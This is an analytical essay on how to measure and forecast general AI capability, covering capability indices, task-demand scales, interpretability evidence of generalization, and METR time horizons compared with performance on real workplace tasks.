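Epoch AI's capabilities index assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, and they estimated the difficulty of the tests at the same time as the capability of the models:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

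$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope, which controls how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o should score about 33 percent and GPT-5 about 88 percent.

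Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Unlike a combined measure that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, it assumes no relationship between capability and computing power. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81 percent of the variation on average. Capability also explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks.

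A single number can therefore summarize many results, though Ho and colleagues say it cannot capture everything a model can do. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what remains after removing the common factor. The first component explained about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed for it. The second was only slightly larger than components found in random data of the same shape. It gave positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions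 of Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had apparently not made its models equally good at mathematics.

This result is weak because the second component could be mostly noise. Many scores were also missing, and the analysis filled them in using similar models, which may have made the pattern look more regular than it was.

### Why the scores rise together

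The same essay describes two worlds that could produce these scores and would look much the same on benchmarks. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one separately.

The main objection to treating a common factor as a sign of generality is that the factor describes differences between models. Larger models with more and better data may do better at both law and chemistry even if learning law never helps any of them with chemistry. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children because both increase with age, even though neither affects the other.

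In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of weights had a correlation of 0.54 with general ability, so a linear relationship with size accounts for only about 29 percent of the variance in ability. Training data might explain some of the rest, but they did not measure it. Epoch AI offers better evidence against a purely contingent world. Early language models trained on loosely filtered web text beat specialized systems on many language tasks, even though nobody had prepared them for each task separately. The training experiments that found transfer from mathematics to other subjects also count against a purely contingent world, although the transfer was uneven.

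For someone forecasting a line of models, the reason scores rise together may not matter for a while. If developers keep investing in every domain, scores will keep rising together whether the cause is a shared general ability or the investment itself. In domains that developers neglect, we would expect improvement only if the cause is a general ability. A factor calculated from existing tests contains no information about those domains, so, as in Goodman's emerald problem, the existing evidence fits both predictions.

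The factor also comes from a sample of models that developers meant to be general, so it can't show how the scores of narrow systems would differ. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which excludes most specialists. AlphaZero could not get an index score at all, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low one despite being very capable in its own field.

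Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that has not leaked into their training data, and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. Outsiders can only guess what is unusual for a model, but ARC-AGI-3 came fairly close to such a test. Two models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 scored differently on it.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Factors also change whenever researchers add new models or tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rating the questions themselves. It has 18 scales, each from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it takes, which matters because ten easy sums are harder to get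 entirely right than one.

GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. Fifteen language models then answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50 percent chance of success, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on the other scales.

A later version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), shows how these profiles explain conflicting results. A small DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 0 to 2, but 13.3 percent on the hard problems of OlymMATH, which demand levels of about 4 or 5. It scored 59.1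 percent on GPQA, whose questions need less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems but much more scientific knowledge. All three tests are supposed to measure reasoning, but any one score alone would have given a badly wrong picture of the model.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They report its accuracy as AUROC, the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

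The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the program's training, and 0.75 for entire benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions matched the 0.84 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an announcement of the method, reports about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks, but that figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks.

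These predictions are a stricter test than a correlation because they have to work on benchmarks the program has not seen. The fall from 0.84 to 0.75 gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to predict performance on new benchmarks. However, the new benchmarks were all written questions with definite answers, and few required spatial reasoning or social understanding.

The profiles show narrowness more directly than a single score does, since a narrow system should have high abilities on a few scales and low ones elsewhere. Reasoning models did better than others at mathematics and logic, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and understanding people's beliefs. That looks like a broad gain, though only about 300 questions tested understanding of people's beliefs. A profile describes what a model can do now, so researchers would need profiles of successive models to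 see which abilities are spreading.

### Predicting ability from records of work

When several models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores barely distinguish them, but their written solutions may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to use those differences. The researchers took problems that the three best models of one half-year had all solved. They showed an AI judge two correct solutions, one from an older model and one from a newer one, and asked which came from the more capable model. They used many such choices to estimate each newer model's ability on harder problems that the judge never saw.

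Across 16 newer models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 from assuming that every new model was as able as the average older one. The researchers then used records from one domain to predict ability in another. The table shows the squared errors, so lower is better.

| Ability predicted | From records in the same domain | From coding or cybersecurity records | From mathematics or science records | Assuming the older models' average |
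|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.35 | 2.52 (mathematics), 1.59 (science) | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.16 (mathematics), 0.94 (science) | 1.39 |
| Mathematics | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.31 | – | 1.32 |
| Science | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.31 | – | 0.65 |

Records of coding and cybersecurity work predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as records from those subjects did. Records from mathematics and science did not predict ability in coding and cybersecurity significantly better than assuming the average. A record of an agent at work is therefore more useful to an observer with limited time than a set of correct answers to exam questions.

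One explanation is that agents' work draws on a wider range of abilities, such as planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. Another is that judges learn little about any ability from mathematics solutions, since using them did not produce a statistically significant improvement even in predicting mathematical ability. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because all the coding and cybersecurity tasks involved agents and none of the mathematics and science tasks did.

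The results also don't show that learning to code makes a model better at mathematics. If these models' abilities rise together for any reason, evidence of one will predict the other. The judges' decisions could also be superficial. In one published example, the judge preferred a longer derivation regardless of the order in which the answers were shown, and missed a mistake in it.

The method failed when training changed. Judges that relied on models from late 2024 greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025. The squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same period. Hiding the new models' reasoning from the judges removed only about half the error.

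### Measuring breadth without a hidden ability

*On the Measure of a Model* argues that researchers should stop looking for a hidden quantity called intelligence and measure generality directly. It notes that models rank differently on the ARC puzzles than on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is a good reason to be cautious about ARC, but it doesn't refute the common factor, a pattern across dozens of tests. People may also vote partly for a pleasant style.

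Besides average performance, the paper proposes measuring how success depends on difficulty. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system solves, and $\bar h$ the average difficulty weighted by that share. Generality is then

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves half of all tasks up to difficulty 2. Their total success is equal, but the first has a generality of about 3.5 and the second about 1.7. The second could be a specialist that solves even the hardest tasks in its own field but fails the easiest ones elsewhere. The 15-puzzle model similarly solved scrambled boards but failed on a solved one.

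The formula is misleading when systems differ in total success. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 can do everything the other two can, yet its generality is only 1.2. An observer should therefore use the formula only to compare systems with about the same total. The formula is useful there because an ordinary score doesn't distinguish a specialist from a generalist, but the comparison still requires easy tasks from outside the specialist's field.

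## What a network's internals reveal

If two systems give the same answers on every test an observer can think of, the observer can still examine their internals to see how they produce those answers. A network that uses a rule valid throughout a domain should succeed on cases outside its training data, while one that combines several partial rules should fail on cases those rules don't cover.

### Memorizing first and generalizing later

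The clearest successes of this approach come from an odd kind of learning, in which a network generalizes long after it has fit its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do after 12. A network trained on half of the division table got nearly all its training questions right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalizing to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly everything right.

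An observer at step 50,000 would have seen a flat test score and concluded that the network could only memorize. On a more complicated table, networks memorized their training data but did not generalize within the 100,000-step limit, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. We can't tell from their scores whether more training would have helped.

The delay depends on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and removed it in networks trained on arithmetic.

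### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks computes. It had a single layer and learned to add modulo 113 from 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ as follows:

1. It turns each number into an angle, as if placing it on a clock face with 113 marks. At frequency $k$, the number $n$ has the angle $2\pi kn/113$.
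2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$. Angles wrap around a circle, so the sum wraps around too.
3. It compares the result with the angle of every possible answer $c$. The cosine of the difference is largest when $c$ is correct.
4. It does this at five frequencies, adds up the cosines, and picks the answer with the highest total:

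$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

The $\alpha_k$ are weights. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which wraps around to 37. At frequency 14 alone, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

To check that the network works this way, the researchers deleted everything in its output except the five frequencies, and its loss fell by 70 percent. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much higher.

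They then went back through the training run with two new measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain, and it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | It memorizes the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
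| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | It builds the circuit and relies on it more and more |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | It sheds the memorized answers |

The network probably switched from a memorized table to the circuit because training penalized large weights and the circuit needs smaller ones.

For thousands of epochs, the internal measures showed progress that the test score did not. But the researchers knew which frequencies to watch only because they had already studied the finished network, and they say they could not have predicted when the jump would come. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) describes measures that don't require studying the finished network first. It examines a language model with 7 billion weights, in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text. As the model generalizes, different examples take more similar routes through these parts,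 and the paper reports that this similarity tracks generalization accurately without a test set.

A network can follow an exact rule and still be extremely narrow. Nanda and colleagues' network handles its whole table, but it cannot represent a number above 112.

Failing to find a rule in a network is also weak evidence that it lacks one. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use a disorderly mix of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that this apparent disorder came from analyzing them with a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication revealed a simple method that uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition.

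### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text look much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They gave each model prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on a different arithmetic prompt, to see which components changed the answer.

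In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers to arithmetic problems. Most of them responded to a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range a little more likely. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. When the correct answer is 158, many such neurons each make it slightly more likely, and their combined effect makes it the most likely answer.

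The researchers matched 91 percent of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent. Accuracy on other sums fell less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or pure memory.

A neuron for results between 150 and 180 does not help with six-digit numbers, so this method does not look like it will extend. But the experiment made a general method hard to use. Llama 3 reads each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, which hides the digits that school methods work on, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models reading one digit at a time might differ. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas a model that writes out its working can build a general method from small sums it already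 does reliably. GPT-6 Astra similarly kept the rules of unfamiliar games in written notes, so inspecting its weights alone would not have revealed them.

### A street map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes almost always produced a legal turn, and 97 percent of its routes for new trips were the shortest possible.

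Their main probe uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A model with a proper map should accept the same continuations for both. A perfect map scores 1 on this test, and the model scored 0.10. It also handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of its moves with random legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. When they replaced 10 percent, it fell to 8 percent.

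Another model, trained on random walks through the city, scored 0.50 on the probe. It still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when random turns replaced half its moves. But the map the researchers reconstructed from its routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that this model, too, was far from having the true map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-wandering model and found an accurate map. Each intersection had its own pattern of internal activity, which let them read the taxi's position. To test whether the model used these patterns, they replaced the current one with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. The model made the correct turn for the new position in 93 percent of trials, compared with 8 percent when they inserted a random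 intersection's pattern.

The model's mistakes came largely from losing track of where it was. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. On long trips that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training, the correct pattern weakened and a wrong one could replace it. Artificially strengthening the correct pattern raised success on a hard detour test from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. Vafa and colleagues were right that the model was fragile, but they blamed a bad map when the model was using a good map poorly.

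The original conclusion holds for the models trained on shortest routes. In the table, an intersection counts as readable if the researchers could identify it from the model's activity at least 90 percent of the time. In the detour test, about three quarters of the model's moves are replaced with the legal turn it ranks lowest.

| Training routes | Weights | Readable intersections (%) | Success with detours (%) |
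|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 89 million | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 1.5 billion | 17.1 | 0.2 |
| Random | 1.5 billion | 99.6 | 63.1 |
| Random | 88 million | 99.7 | 77.5 |
| Random, with an added training goal | 88 million | 99.9 | 78.5 |

The internal measure clearly separates the models that handle detours from those that do not, even though the first three models choose legal turns almost every time on ordinary routes. However, an observer could have made the same forecast just by knowing which routes each model trained on. Among the three good models, the measure hardly varies, but success varies by 15 points.

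Training data mattered far more than size here, as it did for the Procgen agents. The network's design also mattered. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which introduced the added training goal, found that adding layers helped a great deal on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped at all.

### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law behind them. The model had 109 million weights and was trained on 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

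Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A model that had learned this should need only a little more training to predict forces. The researchers gave it that training, then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When the search was run on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

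This probe tests how a model learns rather than what is inside it, and there is some evidence that it predicts transfer. Among networks trained on the board game Othello, those that did better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the input format. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighboring symbols meant neighboring places. The researchers instead gave transformers ordinary numbers, added noise during training, and varied how many earlier positions the models could see. They then measured, on a scale where 1 is perfect, how well the models' internal activity encoded two descriptions of an orbit.

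| Earlier positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

When the model could see a long stretch of an orbit's past, it fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler did, but when it could see only a short stretch, it computed forces, as Newton did. The ellipse version predicted familiar orbits more accurately, so selecting by prediction error would have rejected the version that encoded the deeper law. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force version could handle radically new situations.

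They also knew what they were looking for. They tried a view of two positions because Newton's law needs only two, and they searched the network for forces because physicists already have a formula for them. An observer checking whether a leading model has found a general rule in, say, economics has no such formula to look for.

### Patchy models can still go far

A model can be incoherent without being near its limit. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on a version of the probe that checked whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. Its successors later mastered many kinds of task that it could not do.

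Many tasks also need only a rough model of the world. Under the theorem that general agents contain world models, the world model of an agent with short goals need not be very accurate. Partial rules can work on many new tasks if those tasks combine the same parts in new ways. They are most likely to fail after a small change, as the shortest-route model did when it had to take a few detours.

### Forecasts made before the test

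Most of this work explains successes and failures researchers had already seen. *Position* (2026) argues that an interpretation should instead predict when a model will generalize and when it will fail. Li and colleagues tried this with their 270 bracket networks, some of which had learned to count brackets and others to check nesting. They looked at attention heads, the components that control which symbols a network draws on. Using only familiar strings, they searched for heads that distinguished the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which correct nesting never allows.

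Networks with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Networks with a single layer never learned that rule, and none had such a head. Similarly, among 79 small language models that turned statements into questions, those with a head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", tended to form unfamiliar questions correctly.

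Surprisingly, some of the bracket heads interfered with the nesting rule, even though they were a sign that a network had it. When the researchers disabled the attention patterns of networks with one type of head, those networks applied the rule more accurately. A feature can therefore indicate a behavior without helping to produce it.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether a language model's individual answers would be correct in tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, causal features, which help produce the answer, gave better predictions than features chosen without regard to their role. This result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, who predicted which rule a whole network had learned rather than whether individual answers would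 be correct.

Neither method is ready to predict whether a leading model will keep generalizing. The bracket networks had at most three layers, and Li and colleagues could recognize the sign because they had trained hundreds of networks and knew both candidate rules. They expect single heads to matter less in larger models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting generalization failures a significant challenge for interpretability. Both methods also predict only how models will handle unfamiliar cases of tasks they already do. To forecast a plateau, researchers would have to predict from a model's internals whether it, or its successor, will learn a kind of task that it cannot yet do.

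## How far test performance carries into real work

People who use a model can see whether it does useful work, even though nobody can yet predict from its weights how far it will generalize. If a line of models is gaining broad competence, it should improve at jobs that nobody built a test for, as well as on tests. METR's time horizon is the most common way to connect test performance to real work, because it expresses a test result as an amount of human work.

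### How METR computes a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at such a number with its later suite of 228 tasks:

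1. METR writes a task, such as "train this classifier", and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempt the task while METR times them, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 30 and 120 minutes give 60. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure.
3. The AI system attempts the task several times on its own.
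4. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ is higher for more capable systems, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths.

| Human time (minutes) | Tasks solved out of 10 | Fitted chance of success |
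|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 92% |
| 16 | 8 | 77% |
| 64 | 5 | 50% |
| 256 | 2 | 23% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 8% |

The best fit is $\alpha = 3.6$ and $\beta = 0.6$. The chance of success is 50 percent when the right side of the formula is zero, which happens at $\log_2 t = 6$, or 64 minutes. For an 80 percent chance, the right side must equal $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, which gives about 13 minutes.

A horizon of 64 minutes means that the model can replace 64 minutes of human labor in one go, if the user can tolerate failure half the time. It does not mean that the model can work alone for 64 minutes, because AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do.

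Solving more long tasks can also lower a model's 80 percent horizon. If the invented model had solved three of the longest tasks instead of one, its 50 percent horizon would rise to about 91 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon would fall to about 10 minutes. The fitted curve flattens to accommodate the extra successes, which lowers the estimated success rate on short tasks even though the model did no worse on them.

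### A robust trend with uncertain levels

METR's original data showed the best horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or 3.3-fold growth each year. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year.

The choice of tasks affects these figures. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then measured some models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports the changes.

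| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on the new suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models mostly rose, so growth looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models largely overlapped. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

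The scale is least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for current models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more. With so little data, the results also depend more on the fitting method. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its calculation, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent, while older models' horizons changed less.

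*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of the lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Succeeding on one or two more of them would noticeably lengthen a model's measured time horizon. Many of these tasks involved cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, so a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by fine-tuning on similar prompts.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how far off the human completion times could be. METR bases these times only on successful attempts, and accounting for failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If stronger engineers took the harder tasks,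 those tasks would look too short and METR would be underestimating growth, but this bias couldn't be tested without more data from METR.

An observer can therefore trust the growth in METR's time horizons more than any single horizon. But METR uses mostly automatically scored software tasks, so this is still growth on one kind of work.

### Tenfold longer, but how much harder?

A steady doubling time suggests steady progress, but only if each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public results for 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, $f$, that all the systems share:

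$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

If METR's assumption were right, $f$ would be a straight line. It was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted held-out results better than the old ones.

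GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and the best models of early 2025 had reached about an hour. Part of the fast growth in between may reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty rises slowly, rather than faster progress. That range can't explain the growth since then, because the curve of difficulty against task length is nearly straight again above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that nobody should extend the trend to tasks lasting months without checking how difficulty grows at those lengths.

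The choice of curve affects estimates of a model's reliability more than it affects how models rank. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted two formulas to results on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. One was METR's, and the other was a simpler formula in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs, as if the solver ran the same risk of a fatal mistake every minute. The two formulas ranked the models almost identically and gave similar horizons. But under exponential decay the 80 percent horizon is always 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, which for the invented model would be about 21 minutes instead of 13.

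### Horizons outside software

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects to measuring a task's difficulty in hours of human labor. Digging a canal across Mexico, factoring an enormous number and persuading a head of state to end a war are all hard, but for such different reasons that their difficulty may not be comparable in hours. A model could be ahead of people on one kind of difficulty and far behind on another, and an average horizon would not show the difference.

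In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon measure to existing benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science questions, computer use and self-driving. Horizons differed by more than a hundredfold. Many coding and reasoning benchmarks had horizons of an hour or more, while the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about two minutes, possibly because the models had poor tools for it. Computer use was improving about as fast as the other areas, except self-driving, which improved much more slowly.

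The objection was right about levels, and a horizon measured on software is a poor guide to how long a task a model can manage elsewhere. The growth rates give more support to the expectation that competence will spread, since a domain that starts far behind but keeps doubling as fast will reach the same level later. However, all of these domains had benchmarks with definite scores, so the study provides little evidence about work that is hard to score.

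### Tasks that need judgment

In November 2026 METR added tasks of that sort. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

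Designs for the first task still improved. A year earlier, the best were "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". This is consistent with the failure, since a design can meet a minimum standard without being something a researcher would use. The improvement is more informative about breadth than the failure is, because a model at the limit of its competence should not have improved at all. But the improvement was only one or two grades on a coarse scale, as rated by a few colleagues. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

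METR's tests of individual models show the same unevenness. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. METR (2026) later found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, largely because of the training contest. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

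Epoch AI found that AI capabilities have improved faster in recent years, but its measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where laboratories can check answers automatically. It warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

### What happens to delegated work

Companies that use their own agents have better data than any benchmark can provide, because the data comes from tasks that somebody wanted done. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents. Without help, the agents finished 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

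Success rates differ widely between the tasks behind these averages. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that its researchers now delegate different tasks, which could explain some of the rise since March. If the agents did only these two kinds of work and never improved at either, increasing the share of checks from 20 to 60 percent would still raise overall success from 36 to 57 percent.

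The success rate could equally understate the improvement, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a tool. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often, which suggests that this was happening. Without results on a fixed set of tasks, nobody outside the company can tell whether the true gain was larger than the figures show.

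In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. This is strong evidence that a leading index score does not guarantee acceptable work. However, it comes from one small employer, and because it covers only one date, it doesn't show whether the models are getting closer to the standard.

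The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a wider range of occupations. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design, each already completed by a human professional. People compare an agent's version with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects.

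The same generation of models had time horizons of several hours on METR's tasks, so the contrast was extreme, but it is a poor guide to models released since. The projects also differ from METR's tasks in several ways. They are long, they often require images, sound or three-dimensional designs, and a client's taste decides the result. A model can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to judgment, such as being unable to open a design file.

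Ethan Mollick, who studies how people work with AI, thinks the remaining weaknesses have become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind them in important parts of many tasks. In his experience, simple errors and made-up facts are no longer the problem. If he is right, tests that count such errors will increasingly miss what limits the models at work.

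### How large is the gap?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons at 80 percent success with horizons calculated from work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's workplace horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimates that the best model of September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 177 times Google's. This puts the workplace horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

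For the benchmark horizons in this comparison, Naam used estimates based on scores from Epoch AI's index because METR had not measured them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization skips some models because of limited capacity. Any error in converting the index scores to horizons would also make the ratios inaccurate.

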